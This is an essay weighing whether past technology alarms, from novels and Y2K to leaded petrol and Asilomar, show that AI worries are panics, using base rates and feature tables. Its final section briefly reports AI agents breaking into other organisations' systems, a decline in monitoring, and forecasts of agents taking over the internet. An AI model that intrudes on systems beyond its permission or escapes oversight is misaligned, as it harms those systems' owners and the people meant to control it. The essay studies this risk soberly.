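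That is far from a record of constant error, but it may not apply to alarms about media. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists thalidomide, asbestos and the pesticide DDT among Mazur's cases. Researchers can measure how much of a substance people absorb and test it on rats. Many such alarms begin with a laboratory result, which makes them more likely to be right than a complaint about novels. People who fear a new medium often also object to a change in manners or morals, and no experiment can show whether those objections are right. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of alarms about media.

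### Collections of failed fears

Many people who make the panic argument learned their examples from Pessimists Archive, the collection that also counted the suicides linked to *Werther*. Its founders believe that "the best antidote to fear of the new" is to look back at fear of the old, and its website says its supporters back it to encourage and defend technological progress. Andreessen cited it in his 2023 essay as proof of a clear pattern. In an endorsement quoted by Pessimists Archive, the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng wondered whether it would one day feature today's warnings of extinction.

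A collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, though the clippings are genuine and show that people have feared a wide range of harmless things. Suppose newspapers had carried 100 alarms about new technologies, of which 40 were right. A collector interested in panics might keep 50 of the 60 false alarms and, by accident, two of the 40 correct ones. A reader who took the collection for the whole record would conclude that about 4% of alarms are right, when the true figure is 40%.

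Collections of warnings that proved right are selective too. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, covered only dangers that governments had been slow to act on. Anyone who relied on it alone would think that every warning deserves to be believed. Its editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

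### Harms that people prevented

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. This prevention paradox distorts the record even when nobody deliberately collects fears that didn't come true. The ozone layer and the year 2000 bug are the usual examples, but the evidence that action prevented harm is much stronger for the ozone layer.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy this ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening over Antarctica every spring. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the gases. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

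The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) says that the ozone layer has been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to the Chinese news report *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (王, 2026). A single year proves little because, as WMO acknowledges, the weather also affects the size of the hole. The weather caused a greater loss of ozone in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, says the long-term recovery is still on track.

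Scientists had therefore measured the damage to the ozone layer and identified its cause before the treaty took effect, and they saw the decline stop after countries cut the gases. This is very strong evidence that the warning was right and that acting on it worked. Yet ozone depletion is one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 supposed false alarms, taken from a 1994 book. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that people who deny climate change still cite ozone depletion as a disaster that never happened.

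The year 2000 bug is harder to judge. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted that power, transport and banking would fail together on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, but organisations had spent about $300 billion on preparations, according to an estimate in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*.

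*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged that the United States had been right to spend its $100 billion share. The bug certainly existed. The committee listed delayed Medicare payments, a degraded spy satellite system and hundreds of other problems, most of which technicians had fixed quickly. An official American report also cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies said they had had such faults before 1 January 2000.

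The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. The best evidence in his *The Y2K scare* (2005) comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Many small firms and schools in richer countries made no repairs. They had hardly more trouble than anyone else, which suggests that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

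Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that countries that did little depended less on technology, but Quiggin calls this absurd for a country with as many computers as Italy. The Senate committee suggested that latecomers had copied other countries' solutions and made many repairs in the last two months of 1999. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wondered whether small firms had bought standard software that its makers had already fixed. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems. That could explain why small faults such as wrong invoices went unreported, but no country could have hidden a national blackout.

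If Italy benefited from other people's repairs, its quiet New Year can't show what would have happened without any repairs. But there probably wouldn't have been a general collapse even then. Much of the fear of one concerned chips built into lifts, power stations and other equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but tests later in 1999 pointed to 0.001%. The repairs do seem to have prevented a great deal of trouble with payrolls and accounts.

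Quiggin also points out that managers had little to lose by ordering repairs, since they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. A manager who advised waiting would have got the blame for any failure. Claims that a warning prevented disaster therefore need evidence, as do claims that it was needless. For the year 2000 bug that evidence is thin, because hardly anyone did serious research on the costs and benefits, as Quiggin complained later in *Y2K*.

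### Warnings that no survivor could confirm

No prediction of human extinction has come true, but we would see the same record however dangerous the past had been, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to see it.

Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each of which receives five warnings of extinction over its history. If each warning has a 10% chance of being right, about 590 planets survive all five. If the chance is 1%, about 951 survive. Historians on every surviving planet will find the same record of five warnings and no extinctions, so they can't tell from it whether the chance was 10% or 1%.

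A larger share of safer planets survive, but philosophers disagree about whether that makes survival some evidence of safety. Even if it does, five failed warnings raise the odds of the lower risk over the higher one by a factor of only about 1.6, which is much weaker evidence than a perfect record seems to offer.

This problem affects only warnings that everyone will die. Many people would survive mass unemployment, a harmful chatbot or most temporary losses of control over an AI system, so a record of warnings about these could be accurate. Alexander cites the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as cases of mass death that people had foreseen. One of his readers objected that nobody had predicted any of them far enough in advance to count. If that is right, these disasters show that terrible things happen, but not that people are good at warning of them.

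### Choosing the reference class

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how to combine a base rate with evidence about a new case. It is simplest with odds. If one alarm in ten is right, the odds that an alarm is right are 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the alarm is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the alarm is false. Suppose investigators test a new technology and find an early sign of the harm people fear. Suppose also that they would find such a sign 80% of the time if the alarm were right and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 that the alarm is right by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31%.

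The table repeats the calculation for three reference classes. The starting figure for chemicals is Mazur's count, and the other two are assumptions. Most of the original fears about novels, crime serials and comics did not come true, so 10% is a plausible guess for media. Armies have used many of the weapons that people dreaded, including poison gas and atomic bombs, so the assumed figure for weapons is 80%.

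| Reference class | Before the evidence | Ratio of 1/4 (evidence against) | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media | 10% | 3% | 31% | 85% |
| Industrial chemicals | 58% | 26% | 85% | 99% |
| Weapons technology | 80% | 50% | 94% | 99.5% |

After a moderately worrying test result, the alarm is probably false if we class the technology with comic books and probably right if we class it with pesticides. Moving the technology from media to chemicals multiplies the starting odds that the alarm is right by about 12, so the choice of class matters more than the test result. Only very strong evidence, such as a likelihood ratio of 50, makes the alarm probably right in all three classes.

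The classes also differ in what counts as a correct warning. A valid warning about a chemical in Mazur's sample concerned a real threat to health, but not necessarily a catastrophe, so his figure doesn't show that a warning of human extinction has a 58% chance of being right.

AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these classes. A chatbot that keeps a teenager company has much in common with radio and novels, an agent that breaks into other people's computers has more in common with a weapon, and neither is much like a pesticide. People who call the whole alarm a media panic have already assumed that AI resembles earlier media, which is the third premise of the panic argument. They can't defend that assumption by citing the low base rate, because the base rate depends on which class they put AI in.

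Someone who can't decide between the classes can average their base rates, weighted by how likely she thinks each class is to fit. If she thinks a particular worry is 70% likely to belong with media, 20% with chemicals and 10% with weapons, her starting estimate is 7% plus 11.6% plus 8%, or about 27%. That is nearly three times the media base rate of 10%, even though she thinks the media comparison is probably right.

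### When a low chance justifies action

Even an alarm that is probably false can be worth acting on. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. In the simplest calculation, a precaution is worthwhile if:

chance the alarm is right × size of the harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the precaution

The 1976 flu vaccination shows how this works. A new strain of swine flu had infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. A milder pandemic in 1968 had cost the country about $3.9 billion, according to figures that Hansen and Tickner cite. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, or $1.95 billion, it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7%.

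The flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter. Only 40 million of about 200 million Americans had been vaccinated, too few to explain its absence, so the alarm was false. The precaution also did harm. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. Lawsuits helped push the total cost to about $225 million. To justify that cost, the chance of a pandemic would have had to be above 11%, even without putting a value on the deaths. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew then. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, which would have avoided the side effects, but officials feared they could not distribute it in time.

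The same arithmetic applies to AI. If an alarm has a 10% chance of being right, a precaution that costs $10 billion and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $200 billion. A low base rate is therefore a weaker reason to ignore an alarm when the possible harm is larger.

For the largest dangers, whether a precaution is worthwhile depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody knows. If people valued humanity's survival at $1,000 trillion, a $10 billion precaution that halved the risk of extinction would be worthwhile if that risk were above 1 in 50,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's two survey results for extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million, fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Alexander warns that reasoning from tiny chances of enormous harm eventually leads to absurd conclusions, and that nobody has a good theory of where to stop.

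## Which features separate justified alarms from panics, and which AI worries have them

We can look for features that are more common among alarms that prove right than among those that prove false, instead of arguing over which past alarms AI resembles. A feature that every alarm has can't help us distinguish the two. People must also be able to check for the feature before they know whether the alarm was right.

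### Seven features to check

People who raise an alarm may state a mechanism, the steps by which the technology would cause the harm. Others can then look for each step, so a false claim has more chances to fail. Direct evidence, meaning that someone has observed the harm or an early form of it in real use, is better still.

Evidence for an alarm may also grow stronger as research improves. Larger samples and better controls should make a real harm clearer and shrink a result that came from bias or chance. Checking this takes at least two rounds of research, so it can't help when an alarm is new.

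Expert warnings matter because experts are more likely to tell a real danger from an imaginary one. A warning is more credible when it goes against the expert's own interest, since greed can't explain it. Such restraint is unusual. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases, roughly comparable to AI, in which private actors coordinated to reduce a risk with little government involvement. Reassurance from people who profit from it is less credible, because they would offer it whether or not the product was safe.

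The last two features, harm that is hard to reverse and exposure that people cannot avoid, are better evidence of how much harm a mistake would do than of whether the alarm is correct. People tend to give up a product that visibly hurts them, which limits the damage. If they can't avoid it, the harm can spread, and researchers may have no unexposed group for comparison.

### The settled cases

The tables compare six claims on these features. Only two proved right: that machines would ruin particular trades, and that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The other four were that novels corrupted their readers, that radio serials made children delinquent, that video games turned players into violent criminals, and that machines before AI would cause lasting mass unemployment.

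| Feature | Novels | Radio serials | Game violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Yes: readers learn that love is irresistible | Yes: children copy crimes | Yes: play brings aggressive thoughts to mind |
| Direct evidence | No: a few anecdotes | No: delinquents and other boys had similar tastes | Partly: a link with mild aggression, not crime |
| Evidence grows stronger | No: nobody measured the harm | No: little research followed | No: the link shrank in better studies |
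| Expert warnings against interest | Partly: some novelists warned readers | No: most experts were reassuring | Partly: some psychologists warned, at no cost to themselves |
| Hard to reverse | Partly: a lost reputation could last | Partly: a criminal record could last | Yes: people feared killings |
| Hard to avoid | No: people could read other books | No: parents could switch off the radio | No: players could choose other games |
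| Doubters profit | Yes: booksellers | Yes: broadcasters | Yes: game companies |

| Feature | Mass unemployment | Ruin of particular trades | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Yes: machines replace labour | Yes: a machine does the worker's job | Yes: lead builds up in the body |
| Direct evidence | No: weak demand explained most unemployment | Yes: weavers lost pay and work | Partly: deaths in factories, not in the street |
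| Evidence grows stronger | No: unemployment fell after the famous warnings | Yes: census records show lasting losses | Yes, but only from the 1960s |
| Expert warnings against interest | Partly: eminent scholars warned, others disagreed | Partly: Ricardo reversed his own view | Yes: leading doctors had nothing to gain |
| Hard to reverse | Partly: governments could create jobs | Yes: the old trades did not recover | Yes: lead stays in bone for years |
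| Hard to avoid | Yes: employers decide | Yes: employers decide | Yes: everyone breathes street air |
| Doubters profit | Yes: employers | Yes: mill owners | Yes: the makers, who also paid for research |

All six alarms had a stated mechanism and doubters who profited from the product, so neither feature separates the right alarms from the false ones. It works better to ask whether the mechanism had already been observed and whether the doubters controlled the research. Doctors had long seen lead accumulate and poison workers, whereas the idea that a serial could turn a child into a thief was only a plausible story. Every seller profits from doubt about a product's harms, but the makers of leaded petrol also controlled most of the research for 40 years.

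Growing evidence is the only feature that matches all six outcomes, but for leaded petrol it came decades late. In 1925 the direct evidence against leaded petrol was about as incomplete as the evidence against violent games in 2001.

A good match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows how the cases ended. Even if we scored each case yes or no by tossing a coin, a given feature would match all six outcomes one time in 64, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one of seven features would. A harder test is to look for false alarms that had many of these features.

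### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and his student Janet Mertz were working at Stanford on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Mertz mentioned a plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack was alarmed that the bacteria might spread cancer if they escaped from the laboratory. Berg was indignant but dropped the plan, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Two years later other scientists made the technique much easier, and Berg began to get calls from researchers who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment" and had not considered the dangers.

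In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that could copy itself independently. The paper pointed out that *E. coli* can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. It also admitted that its concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause.

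About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On the last evening the lawyers explained who would be liable if someone got hurt, which Berg said "put the fear of God into the audience". The next day the scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of precaution. The lowest requires little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, and the highest requires air locks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. For risky work, researchers were to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and they were to put off some experiments, such as those with toxin genes. The statement also acknowledges that many of the dangers might prove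 smaller or less likely than suspected.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued rules based on these recommendations in 1976. Public alarm grew after the scientists had agreed on how to proceed. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, talked of Frankenstein, and the city council voted for a three-month halt to experiments. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

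By then researchers had published more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA without any sign of harm. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and again in 1980, and made them voluntary in 1981. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that scientists had since done millions of experiments without incident, and that those who had seen no risk were right.

The Asilomar precautions probably did not prevent a disaster, because none followed when the NIH relaxed them. Grace (2015) adds in *The Asilomar Conference* that the weakened bacteria proved hardier than people had thought, so the early precautions had offered less protection than planned. Grace concludes that the feared dangers "appear to have been close to non-existent".

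People still dispute whether the caution was reasonable. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon thought himself a "jackass" for signing. In 1977 he called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters. David Baltimore, another signatory, said decades later that things would have been much worse without the pause. He may have been thinking of public trust as well as disease. *Taking responsibility*, an article for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that letting scientists govern themselves in this way eventually led to distrust.

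Grace points out that the scientists could favour precautions without thinking disaster was likely. The pause affected selected experiments for about seven months, although strict rules slowed research for longer. Asilomar also had a benefit that didn't depend on the feared danger being real, because it made the field's many newcomers with little training in handling microbes learn safer habits, such as not sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth.

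The list would have misled us about recombinant DNA. Experts had warned against their own interest, an escaped organism would have been hard to recall, and people could not have chosen to avoid an epidemic. But there was no direct evidence, and the case for danger weakened within four years. The scientists' sacrifice showed that they were sincere, but they could still be wrong. They also knew more about DNA than about epidemics, and Grace notes that judging the risk often required knowledge of several other fields, including infectious disease, that most of those at Asilomar probably lacked. Alice Hamilton, by contrast, was an expert on lead poisoning.

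When the alarms over leaded petrol and recombinant DNA were new, experts in both cases feared widespread, lasting harm that they could not yet demonstrate. The committee on leaded petrol and the scientists at Asilomar both recommended continued research. Biologists did the research on recombinant DNA and their fear shrank, but the government left research on petrol to the industry, and the public absorbed lead for decades.

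Biologists now face a similar choice about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that would be built from mirror images of natural molecules and might evade the immune system. Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that synthetic biologist Kate Adamala was among those who called for a moratorium on creating them. This alarm shares many features with the one in 1974, and it could still prove right.

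### The famine forecasts

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, began *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, including 65 million Americans, according to Retro Report. That was almost a third of the American population. Later editions moved the famines to the 1980s, according to Cambridge Blog (2017), but the predicted famines did not happen in either decade. Famines commonly killed more than 10 million people per decade in the first half of the twentieth century. That toll has since fallen to about one to two million, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*.

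The prevention paradox can't excuse Ehrlich's forecast. He had written that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", as Smithsonian Magazine reports, so he was wrong even if people did prevent it.

Ehrlich, an entomologist, projected current trends forward as though people would not change their behaviour, according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*. Such projections correctly put China's population above a billion by 2000. But famine depends on much more than the number of people. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* says that people often overemphasise even the supply of food per person, and lists better health among the other reasons for the decline in famine deaths.

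Ehrlich was pointing to a real problem. About a third of the world's people were undernourished when he wrote, according to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, but that share had halved by 2010. The article quotes a later admission by Ehrlich and his wife Anne that their scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", but *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) still argued that the book's basic message had become more important. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, *False Prophets of Doom* called his warning "utterly wrong". That is too sweeping, since population did keep growing, but his confidence about the consequences was unjustified because the hunger of 1968 did not establish that mass starvation was coming.

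### Scoring the AI worries

The next table uses stricter versions of three features. A mechanism counts only if someone has observed it, experts must understand the harm as well as the technology, and doubters must both profit and control much of the evidence. Where a cell has two scores, a sceptic would probably give the first and a worrier the second. Brackets show whether an entry rests on evidence or a forecast.

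| Feature | Jobs | Young people and chatbots | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mechanism | Yes (evidence) | Partly / Yes (evidence) | Partly / Yes (evidence for early steps, forecast for the rest) |
| Direct evidence | Partly / Yes (evidence) | Partly / Yes (evidence) | No / Partly (evidence) |
| Evidence grows stronger | No / Yes (evidence) | Too early to score | No / Yes (evidence) |
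| Expert warnings against interest | No / Partly (forecast) | Partly (evidence) | No / Partly (forecast) |
| Hard to reverse | No / Yes (forecast) | Yes for deaths (evidence); No / Yes for learning (forecast) | No / Yes (forecast) |
| Hard to avoid | Yes (evidence) | No / Partly (evidence) | Yes (forecast) |
| Doubters control the evidence | No (evidence) | Yes (evidence) | Partly (evidence) |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake because some features overlap. Evidence can't grow stronger, for example, unless some already exists. Direct evidence should also count for more than a doubter's financial interest in dismissing the alarm.

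The jobs column combines two claims. The worry about particular occupations resembles the fear for handloom weavers, because AI already does some people's work and call centre employment is shrinking. The main dispute is about young workers in exposed occupations. Worriers can point out that these workers' employment gap has widened, and sceptics that education explains part of it. The sceptics' point bears more directly on whether AI is the cause, but it doesn't account for the whole gap. Outsiders can check both sides' claims against official surveys and payroll records.

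Mass unemployment from AI is still only a forecast. Earlier false alarms about machines are a reason to treat that forecast with caution, but they do not refute it.

Saved conversations show how chatbots can harm young people, but not how often they cause serious harm. Worriers emphasise the deaths, which nobody can reverse, while sceptics emphasise the many users who come to no harm. A teenager can usually stop using a chatbot, though worriers would add that this may be hard for one who depends on it.

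Research on social media is further along than research on chatbots. Sceptics can argue that the case for a large effect has not grown stronger as that research has progressed, though worriers doubt that trials of individuals can settle the question. Chatbot companies hold most of the records that could show whether the alarm about their products is closer to the fear of video game violence or the fear of leaded petrol.

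Loss of control has the most entries that rest on forecasts. Sceptics and worriers agree that AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems. Sceptics blame careless tests, while worriers see the first steps towards loss of control and point to the decline in monitoring. Neither side has direct evidence of an AI system that people were permanently unable to stop.

This worry has much in common with the one about recombinant DNA, including warnings from people who build the technology and harm that could be global and hard to undo. But in 1974 biologists had no example of a recombinant organism doing harm outside the laboratory, whereas AI agents have already caused limited harm outside tests. A run of safe experiments is also less reassuring about AI, because next year's system may be able to do things that this year's could not, whereas the bacteria biologists used in 1980 were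 much like those they had tested in 1978.

Expert opinion about AI has also changed. Grace observed in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI's risks, and that most such efforts concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. Worriers and sceptics would disagree about whether the July 2026 letter from AI companies' employees was a warning against the signers' own interests. AI researchers' expertise is also incomplete in the way Ehrlich's was. He was right that population would grow but wrong about what would follow, and they could be right that AI will become more capable but wrong that people will lose control of it.

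People can at least change their scores when a forecast has a date. If independent tests in September 2027 show that agents are still far from able to take over the internet, Amodei's forecast should count for less, and moving the date, as Ehrlich did, would not restore its value. If the tests show that agents can do this, the table will have evidence where it now has Amodei's forecast.
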